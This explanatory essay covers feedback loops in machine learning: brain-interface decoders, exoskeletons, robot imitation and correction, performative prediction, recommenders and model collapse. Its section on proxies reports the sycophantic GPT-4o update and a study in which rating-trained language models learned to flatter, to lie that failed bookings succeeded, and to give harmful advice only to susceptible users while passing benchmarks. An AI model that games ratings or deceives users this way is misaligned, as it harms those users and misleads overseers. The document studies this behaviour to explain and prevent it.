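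MathWorks' *Crossover Pilot Model*, a software block for simulating pilots, is valid only around the crossover frequency ω_c, where the pair's response is as large as the error, and not for sudden jumps in the target. The person's delay, τ, also limits how fast the pair can react. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put this delay at 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. With the formula above, corrections die out only if ω_c × τ is below π/2, so ω_c must stay below about 6 per second for a delay of 0.25 seconds and below about 16 for a delay of 0.1. This limit concerns speed, whereas Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how many different responses a controller has. Only the pilot learns in this loop, so the learning leaves with the pilot, who can adapt again to the next aircraft.

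### Decoders that change while the user practises

A neural interface records brain activity and passes it to a decoder, a program that converts the activity into movement. Developers usually fit the first decoder while the user watches or attempts movements without controlling anything. This decoder tends to do worse in live use because the user's brain activity changes once they can see and correct the result, as *Real-time EEG-based brain-computer interface to a virtual avatar enhances cortical involvement* explains.

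The remedy is to refit the decoder during practice, when the program has the target's location and the user can be assumed to be trying to reach it. If the cursor heads 30 degrees to the left of the target, the program pairs the brain activity at that moment with the direction the cursor should have taken, and adjusts the decoder to fit. The experimenters in the avatar study updated their decoder every minute. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025), a man with paralysis first tried to move his fingers in time with an animated hand, and the developers then refined the decoder by treating movements away from the target as errors. He never had to point out a mistake, because the target's location showed which movements were wrong. In everyday use the program wouldn't have that location, so the decoder couldn't be corrected this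 way.

Users can also do all the learning themselves. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Ganguly and Carmena (2009) trained a decoder for monkeys on the first day and then left it unchanged. According to a commentary by Lebedev (2017), the decoder used only 10 to 15 neurons, and over several weeks the animals' brain activity changed and then settled into a pattern that gave accurate control. The monkeys even learned to use decoders whose neuron weights the experimenters had randomly reassigned. Because the decoder stayed fixed, the improvement came from the animals' learning, and it levelled off when the pattern settled.

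People can learn this way too. In *Learning to operate an imagined speech Brain-Computer Interface*, Bhadra, Giraud and Marchesotti (2025) trained 15 healthy volunteers for five days to control an interface by imagining syllables. Their control improved overall, although individuals differed widely. A control experiment showed that they needed continuous feedback about what the machine was decoding.

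When user and decoder both learn, they may correct the same error twice. Suppose the cursor drifts 10 degrees to the right. The user aims 10 degrees further left, the decoder also shifts by 10 degrees, and the cursor is now 10 degrees off on the other side. If the user removes a share h of each error and the decoder a share m, then

next error = (1 − h − m) × present error.

If h and m are both 0.5, the error disappears in one round, but if both are 1, it changes sign every round and never shrinks. Engineers can choose m, but *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles* (2025) points out that adaptation in the nervous system is poorly understood and hard to control.

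A larger gain came from a machine that took over part of the task. Lee and colleagues added an AI copilot to an interface whose decoder also adapted during use. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that healthy users reached targets 2.1 times as fast and a paralysed user 3.9 times as fast. The paralysed user moved objects with a robot arm at a success rate of 93% with the copilot, but could not complete the task without it. As with the pilot, the joint score doesn't show how well the decoder reads the brain, since a copilot that can guess the target needs little input from the user. The review leaves unknown targets and changing surroundings to future research, so it isn't clear how much the copilot would help with new tasks.

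After a session, the decoder keeps what it has learned and the user keeps the skill. But the decoder's learning is fitted to one person's brain signals, which change. Neither that learning nor the user's skill would necessarily help the next user.

### Exoskeletons tuned by effort

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that helps move the wearer's legs. The best timing and strength of its push vary from person to person, and wearers may not be able to describe what they need. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a computer finds the settings from measurements of the wearer's body. *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* describes a typical setup, in which the wearer walks on a treadmill while instruments measure their breathing to estimate how much energy walking takes. A common search method, CMA-ES, tests a batch of settings around its current best guess, moves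 the guess towards the settings that required the least energy, and repeats.

In 2017, Juanjuan Zhang and colleagues tuned a device worn on one ankle in this way. Wearers used about 24% less energy to walk than when the same device gave no assistance. Part of such a gain may come from the wearer, who is also learning to walk with the machine.

Like a precise rating, the energy measurement shows which setting was better but not how to improve it, so the computer needs many trials. Each search also ends near the best setting it can find for one person and one kind of walking, and researchers don't assume that this setting will suit other people or conditions. Bryan, Franks and colleagues (2021), in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking*, tuned the device separately for three people with no load, a light load and a heavy load. *Optimized hip–knee–ankle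 exoskeleton assistance at a range of walking speeds* describes the same procedure for three speeds.

The settings remain after the wearer takes the device off, but they may not suit anyone else. More recent work tries to make tuning easier. Monteiro, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Knee Exoskeleton Assistance*, judged effort by the torque between the leg and the device. *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms* (2025) puts the possible saving from a well-tuned hip device at up to 40%, but notes that personal tuning is hard to do outside a laboratory.

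### Why copying goes wrong

Many robots first learn by copying a person. The person steers the robot through a task, and developers train a model to predict the person's actions from what the robot's cameras record. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why small errors then build up. A skilled person rarely strays far from a good path, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back to one. After a small mistake, the robot is in a situation that the recordings don't cover, where another mistake is more likely.

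Suppose the robot has a small chance ε of a first mistake at each of T steps, and that in the worst case every later action is also wrong. A mistake at the first step leads to T wrong actions, one at the second step to T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is roughly

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

Ross and his co-authors give T²ε as the general upper limit. Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". After learning from demonstrations, the robot acts on its own, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the model and let the robot act again, so the robot's mistakes determine which examples it gets next.

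After enough rounds of DAgger, the limit on the robot's extra penalty is about uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the situations the robot itself reaches. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.0001 and u = 5, the limit is 0.5, compared with 100 for copying alone. If the task becomes twice as long, the limits rise to about 1 for DAgger and 400 for copying alone. But these figures assume that the expert could recover from an error within a few steps. If the robot drops a glass, u may be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is then no lower than the limit for copying alone.

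Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where it did better than earlier methods. In one, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program, so the labels don't have to come from a person.

### What a correction tells a robot

In a later variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. This shows the robot where it went wrong and what it should have done, information that a rating leaves out.

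Suppose a robot receives 50 commands a second and has 200 seconds to make an espresso, for a total of 10,000 commands. A failure label carries at most one bit, like a thumbs-down for a chatbot, but identifying the faulty command takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. A corrective movement from the operator can carry far more. The robot has two six-jointed arms and two grippers, so each command consists of 14 numbers, one for each joint and gripper. If the operator sets each number to one of eight levels (3 bits) once a second, a ten-second correction carries up to 14 × 3 × 10 = 420 bits.

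Real corrections carry less information, because much of a movement is predictable from the situation and some of it comes from an unsteady hand. *BEE* (2026) describes a training method that assumes human corrections are reliable in some dimensions of a movement and noisy in others, and gives the reliable dimensions more weight. A robot that only imitates corrections also cannot discover a faster movement than its operator's, whereas reinforcement learning can find one by trial and error.

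### Corrections combined with practice

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a robot through both human guidance and its own practice. An operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a separate program learns to recognise success from camera images. The robot then practises, and when it gets stuck, the operator takes over with a hand-held controller.

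Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for nearly every task, and six hours for fitting a timing belt. The robots then succeeded on every test attempt, usually 100 per task, which makes a failure rate above about 3% unlikely. Robots that learned by imitation, in most cases from the same number of corrections, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. They also took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

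For three tasks, the team also left out some of the human help:

| Training | Inserting a memory card | Fitting a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Practice and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitation of human data | 29% | 41% | 46% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the dashboard task, practice without corrections failed completely, even with about ten times the usual number of demonstrations. Flipping needed no corrections, and they would be hard to give during such a quick movement.

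This is much stronger evidence that feedback raises capability than the studies of chatbot ratings, because the tasks are well defined and the robots did them without help afterwards. But in the tasks that Luo and colleagues plotted, the share of time the operator spent intervening fell to zero as the robot improved, so the feedback ran out. This is the same reversing link that can slow a chatbot's flywheel. The success rate also can't rise above 100%, and because the team trained each skill separately, the operator has to start again with the next one.

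### Longer tasks

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a related method to longer tasks, including the espresso task above. They started with a large model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then let the robot attempt a task, labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and had experts correct the robot during some attempts.

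The developers trained a second model on these attempts to predict how much longer the robot would need to succeed. Its predictions let them judge each action, even though each attempt had only one label. Suppose the model predicts 100 seconds and, one second later, 97. The prediction should have fallen to 99, so the robot's action was 2 seconds better than expected. If the prediction rises to 101 instead, the action was 2 seconds worse than expected. In later rounds, the developers typically marked about 40% of the robot's own actions as good, along with every human correction. They trained the robot on all the data with these marks, then instructed it to produce only good actions.

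The team measured throughput, the number of successes per hour, against the same model after demonstrations alone:

| Task | Attempts without correction | Attempts with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | none | up by 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 1,200 | 720 | doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | more than doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | more than doubled |

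Failures on espresso and varied laundry fell by about half. Success rates passed 90% on every task except varied laundry. The team counted attempts rather than hours of human work. If none of the corrected espresso attempts exceeded the 200-second limit, those attempts took at most 24 hours in total.

The T-shirt result shows that robots can improve without corrections, though people still had to label the attempts. It doesn't show how much the corrections helped elsewhere, because the team didn't train the same task both with and without them. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from practice without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment.

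Amin and colleagues found that experts' corrections to a robot were useful mainly for large mistakes. Interruptions disturb the robot's work, experts aren't consistent, and experts can't easily make the robot faster. As the robot approached the expert's own pace at folding T-shirts, it became hard to correct at all.

The robots kept their improvement after the experts left. One made espresso for 13 hours straight, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. But the gains don't clearly compound. Box assembly became slower after the first round and much faster after the second, while the success rate on T-shirts was near its ceiling after the first. The developers also restarted from the original pre-trained model each round to avoid drift. The data accumulated across rounds, but the improved robot contributed only the new attempts it made.

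### Fewer experts, more robots

Experts who must watch every robot become a bottleneck as a fleet grows. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to avoid this, used on up to 96 robots. People first provide demonstrations and corrections. After that, they only label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the workspace.

A failure label still doesn't show where the error began. The system therefore takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before the end of a failed attempt and searches successful attempts across the fleet for similar moments. It typically picks the ten closest matches and trains the shared model more often on what those robots did next.

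At packing phones, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% in tests of 120 attempts, or from 25 failures to 2. Success rates on the five tasks ended between 93.3% and 99.2% on robots that had not collected any of the training data, so the gain carries over to other machines of the same kind. Larger fleets generally did better because they collected more data, with each robot collecting for the same length of time. But people have to build and install the extra robots, so the better model would produce more data only if its success led people to deploy more of them, which the experiment didn't test. As the robots improve at a task, they also produce fewer of the failures that direct the training.

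Robots would have more to learn from feedback if they took on new tasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that, according to the company, matches specialised models on many tasks and can do some that weren't in its training data. For example, it folded laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. That breadth may come from the variety of its training data, so it doesn't show that correcting a robot at an espresso machine makes it better at folding shirts. Developers could test this by adding corrections on only one task and measuring the change in performance on the others.

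## How a loop can make a machine worse

Feedback can improve a robot partly because people can see whether it has made the espresso. In many other tasks nobody can measure success so directly, so developers rely on a measurable proxy, such as clicks or ratings, for the quality they want. A loop that keeps raising the proxy may lower that quality. A loop can also do harm when its measure is accurate, because the machine may change the people and the data it learns from.

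### Why a higher rating can mean lower quality

A proxy that is a good guide at first can become a bad one. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be warmer, and let x be the amount of warmth they have added. Some warmth helps, because people explain their problems more fully to a friendly chatbot, but a very warm one stops telling them when they are wrong. As an invented example, let the gain in true quality be Q = 4x − x² and the gain in ratings be R = 8x − x². The gain in ratings is larger by 4x because people enjoy warmth even when it doesn't help them.

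| Warmth, x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in ratings | 0 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Gain in quality | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Up to x = 2, ratings and quality rise together, so any test in that range would support using ratings. Beyond 2, quality falls while ratings keep rising until x = 4. Developers who train until ratings peak lose the whole gain in quality, and a more powerful training method only brings them to that point sooner.

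This kind of failure doesn't require positive feedback. If the chatbot overshot to x = 5, its ratings would fall and further training would bring it back to 4. The loop works like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer, which holds a room steadily at the wrong temperature.

One remedy is to stop early. Meta's developers did this after version 12 of their social chatbot by capping the share of comparisons a new version should win according to the reward model's scores. Another is to repair the measure, as Cursor did when its coding agent learned to issue invalid commands. Both remedies need evidence about true quality that doesn't come from the proxy. In the table, for example, you can't tell from the row of ratings that x = 2 is the place to stop.

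### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of this kind involved sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

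OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

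A fairly small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 4 points higher on ratings. If the main reward makes up 90% of the total and ratings 10%, the flattering reply scores half a point lower overall (−0.9 + 0.4). At 75% and 25%, it scores a quarter of a point higher (−0.75 + 1), and training then favours flattery.

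OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It would have had to train the same update without the ratings to isolate their effect. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison with heart reactions at Meta, and the resulting chatbot was bubblier and less helpful, which makes OpenAI's explanation plausible.

OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings can't provide an independent check on a model trained partly to increase such ratings. In the invented example, such a test would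 favour x = 4 over x = 2.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back to the older model solved the immediate problem, and it was quick because that model was still available.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, though probably a better one. The sycophancy tests are more useful in principle because they check for the fault directly.

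Sycophancy would become positive feedback in the strict sense if flattery made people want more of it. A study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, suggests that this could happen. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises the study as finding that sycophantic answers were common across leading AI models. Such answers could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the model, preference for it and dependence on it. If that preference also raises ratings, the next version will get a larger reward for flattery. The study supports one link of this loop, but testing whether the effect builds up would take several rounds of retraining.

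A loop can also form without any retraining. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Suppose someone thanks a chatbot for praising a business plan, and the chatbot stores a note that this person likes encouragement. It then reads that note before assessing the person's next plan. Its output has changed its later input, but the model's internal numbers have stayed the same. The user can break this loop by deleting the note.

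### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI's users noticed the change in GPT-4o because it affected so many of them. A model that flattered or misled only a few people would be harder to catch. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on ratings can produce such a model.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. The simulated users rated its replies, the researchers trained it on the ratings, and the new version then talked to simulated users again. At first, all the users in each setting gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to exploit them:

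| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

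The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and gave harmful advice only to them.

An invented example shows why this behaviour earns higher ratings. Suppose the susceptible 2% approve of harmful advice 90% of the time and sound advice 40% of the time, while everyone else approves of harmful advice 10% of the time and sound advice 70% of the time.

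| Policy | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for the 2% only | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

The targeted policy earns the most approval, so an A/B test would show it as a one-point improvement. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

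Their remedies had mixed results. They added examples from safety training, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. They also used a second language model to veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, although none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking at all.

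No real users took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. The results therefore show what training can produce when some ratings reward harm, but not how often real ratings do. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way. Paid annotators offer some protection against targeting, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. But a trick that works on most annotators would still earn a reward.

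### Predictions that change what they predict

The problems so far have come from ratings that measure the wrong thing, but a loop can also mislead its makers when the measurements are correct. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

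In their notation, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the model's predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on one case Z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged.

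The arithmetic of their coin-tossing example also fits the bank. Suppose that 70% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank treated each of them as a 50% risk. Each extra 10 points of predicted risk raises the interest rate enough to add 2.5 points to the actual default rate. With f for the forecast, the actual rate is 0.7 + 0.25 × (f − 0.5). If the bank starts with a forecast of 50% and uses each year's result as its next forecast, this happens:

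| Year | Forecast | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 76.25% |
| 4 | 76.25% | 76.56% |
| In the long run | 76.67% | 76.67% |

This is positive feedback in the strict sense, with a loop gain of 0.25. The group's original 20 points of risk above 50% grow to 20/(1 − 0.25), or 26.67 points, and stabilize there. The forecast is then exactly right, so checking it against the records would reveal no error, even though 6.67 points of the default rate come from the bank's response to its own forecasts.

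Another forecast has a lower performative risk than the stable one. With squared error as the loss, the stable forecast has an average loss of about 0.179. A forecast of 90% would raise actual defaults to 80% and reduce the loss to 0.170, because outcomes become more predictable as the default rate moves further from 50%. In this case the bank can make its predictions more accurate by making more borrowers default.

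A performative prediction can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. As Perdomo and colleagues note, predictions about crime influence where the police go, and police presence may deter crime. If the 0.25 in the example were −0.25, the yearly forecasts would alternate between too low and too high before settling at 66%, so the original 20 points would shrink to 16.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) guarantees that it will if ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model, is less than γ/β, where γ is the smallest curvature of the loss around its minimum and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The ratio εβ/γ therefore acts as a loop gain that must stay below 1 for the guarantee to hold. But retraining can also settle on a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which it converges on the one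 with the highest performative risk. To avoid this, the bank would have to find out how its decisions affect borrowers, for instance by giving some of them a lower rate at random.

### Recommendations that make people more alike

Recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products, influence some of the behaviour they later learn from. People choose partly from what the system shows them, just as they click more on results near the top of a page. A system that treats those choices as purely a matter of taste will overestimate how much people like what it already recommends.

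Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and every user picked one, based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

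The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that had complete information about users' tastes. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number chosen by at least one of them. For example, if two people choose 50 items each and have 10 in common, their similarity is 10/90, or 11%.

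After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike, and then the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained after every round, all four made users' choices more alike than the ideal system did. The effect grew with each round, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Users who got the least value from the recommendations generally began to choose more like the people whose tastes were closest to theirs. Since users' tastes stayed fixed, the increase in similarity came from the recommendations.

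The comparison between single and repeated training is good evidence that the loop itself caused the effect in the simulation, but weaker evidence about real platforms. The simulated users already knew 98% of an item's value on average, so even a good recommender could add little to what they knew. Chaney and colleagues tried weighting the data to correct for what the system had shown people. In a preliminary test with repeated training, this made users less alike and improved their choices.

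### Bias that passes between people and machines

In that simulation, people's tastes couldn't change, but real people also learn from machines. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53.1% of the time.

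The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. When shown new groups of faces, it classified 65.3% as "sad". Another 50 people did the task alone, then repeated it, this time seeing the network's answer after giving each of their own. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% alone to 56.3% with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. Because they answered each time before seeing the network's answer, they had absorbed its bias and weren't just copying it.

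When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't change significantly. Both the machine's answers and its reputation seem to have mattered. Participants who believed the network was a person ended at 55.3%, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI ended at 54.6%.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human labels it learned from were noisy. Only 63% of them were correct. A network that can't find any pattern in its training labels does best by always giving the more common answer. In a test with random labels, 53% of them "sad", the network answered "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate apart from the same 3-point tilt, the network's bias stayed at 3 points instead of growing.

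A bias of 3.1 points in the first group led to an increase of 6.4 points in the last group. If the same ratio held for every trip around the loop, the loop gain would be about 2, and the bias would grow until everyone answered "sad". But Glickman and Sharot didn't train a new network on the last group's answers, so nobody knows whether a second trip would add as much. The participants also had no other source of feedback. Those who worked alone tended to lose their initial bias with practice, which suggests that people can correct themselves when a biased machine isn't influencing them.

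Two further experiments found that biased machines can also make people more biased. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points increased their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In the other, 100 people repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs. After they looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, the share of white men among their choices rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

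### Training on machine-made text

Machines can also affect their successors without changing anyone's mind. Language models learn mostly from web text, and people now publish a great deal of text written by these models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting damage "model collapse". A model first loses information about rare cases, the "tails" of the distribution. Later generations converge on a narrow range of outputs that bear little resemblance to the original data.

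Models trained on the output of earlier models get worse mainly because every training set is finite. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model writes 1,000 phrases for its successor to learn from. The chance that the phrase doesn't appear is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it is missing, the successor and every later model in the chain may never produce it. Other errors come from models that are too simple for the data and from imperfect training.

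The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. They then trained each new generation on text generated by the one before. Predictions of real text got worse over the generations when the researchers included none of the original text, but the decline was minor when they mixed in a random 10% of it each time. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange passages that it would never have produced.

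Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments throw away old data, while in practice data accumulate. They trained a series of small language models on short children's stories. When they trained each new model only on stories generated by the previous one, the models got worse. When they added those stories to all the earlier data instead, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

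In a simplified mathematical model, the error after n generations grows in proportion to a sum that depends on how the data are handled. If new data replace the old, every generation adds an equal error, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If new data still replace the old but the synthetic set grows with each generation, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. If data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total and adds about 1/n² to the squared error, so the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

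| Generations | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Model collapse therefore differs from the bank's self-fulfilling forecast. When each generation's data replace the previous generation's, each model passes on all the error it inherited and adds some of its own. This resembles a noisy loop with a gain of exactly 1, in which errors add up steadily but don't multiply. When the original data are kept, they pull later models back towards the truth, as in a correcting loop.

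Keeping the old data is the best-supported remedy in these experiments, but it has limits. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping it slowed the decline of an image model trained on 200,000 pictures of faces but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The "original" children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that experiment tested whether later models preserve a starting point, whether or not people wrote it. Saved data also lacks facts and expressions that appeared later.

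More recent work has moved closer to real conditions. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes experiments that used at most 50% synthetic data for one to three rounds, rather than synthetic data alone for many rounds. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) argues that single chains of models represent the web poorly, because thousands of models add to and learn from the same pool of data. It cites an estimate that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered. That figure is a projection and would include a page where a person used AI to polish one paragraph.

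It is unclear whether collapse has already affected released models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the published evidence mixed as of mid-2026. A model could have good average scores and still be affected, because collapse removes rare material first. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities with little text online would therefore suffer most. Filtering out synthetic text might help if developers could recognise it, but according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains any.

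### The supply of fresh human writing

If people ask a chatbot instead of one another, they may publish less for the next model to learn from. The usual example is Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions there fell steeply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The timing suggests that programmers took their questions to the chatbot, but activity had already been declining for years, which many people blamed on the site's strict moderation. Comparing Stack Overflow with similar forums whose members had little access to ChatGPT, or little use for it, can help separate these causes.

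Even if ChatGPT caused most of the fall, the loss to later models depends on which questions disappeared. A model learns little from another copy of a common beginner's question. It would lose much more if experts stopped explaining how to use new software, because no archive contains those answers. Better models lead to fewer public answers, and having fewer answers holds back later models. In Maruyama's terms, this loop has one reversing link, so it is negative feedback and slows improvement.

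Some of the lost information probably goes to the companies that own chatbots. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error, tries its suggestion and reports that it failed produces a record much like a Stack Overflow thread, but only the chatbot's owner can train on it. Shumailov and colleagues expect data from genuine human interactions to become more valuable as synthetic text spreads. If so, the companies with the most users could gain an advantage over their rivals even as the total supply of useful human writing shrinks. The private record also usually lacks a second person who knows the answer, which Stack Overflow provided.

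## Other sources of progress: self-play, automatic checks and money

Not all progress depends on feedback from users. Some machines have improved without any users, and some developers with small audiences stay close to the leaders. Many users also pay, so they may contribute money as well as information.

### Learning Go without human games

The board game Go allows an unusually clean comparison, because the AI company DeepMind built strong programs both with and without records of human play. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started from random moves.

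AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability p and estimates the result as a value v, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win. A search program uses these guesses to explore possible continuations 1,600 times. It arrives at new probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves. AlphaGo Zero plays one of those moves and continues to the end of the game, where the rules determine the result z, either 1 or −1. Training then reduces

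(z − v)² − (the sum of π log p over all moves),

plus a penalty on large internal numbers. If the network gives a move 20% and the search gives it 60%, training pushes the network towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can find still better moves.

This feedback loop involves no people. Its information comes from the rules, which determine who won, and from the computing power the search uses. The search also keeps the loop going by giving the network a stronger player to imitate. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final network scored 3,055 alone and 5,185 with the search.

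After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That result overstates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better design. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network each added about 600 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, they trained a second network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

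A longer run of 40 days, with a larger network, produced a program that beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used a similar method but also had human data and hand-made features. Human games were therefore useful for a quick start but unnecessary for reaching the highest level.

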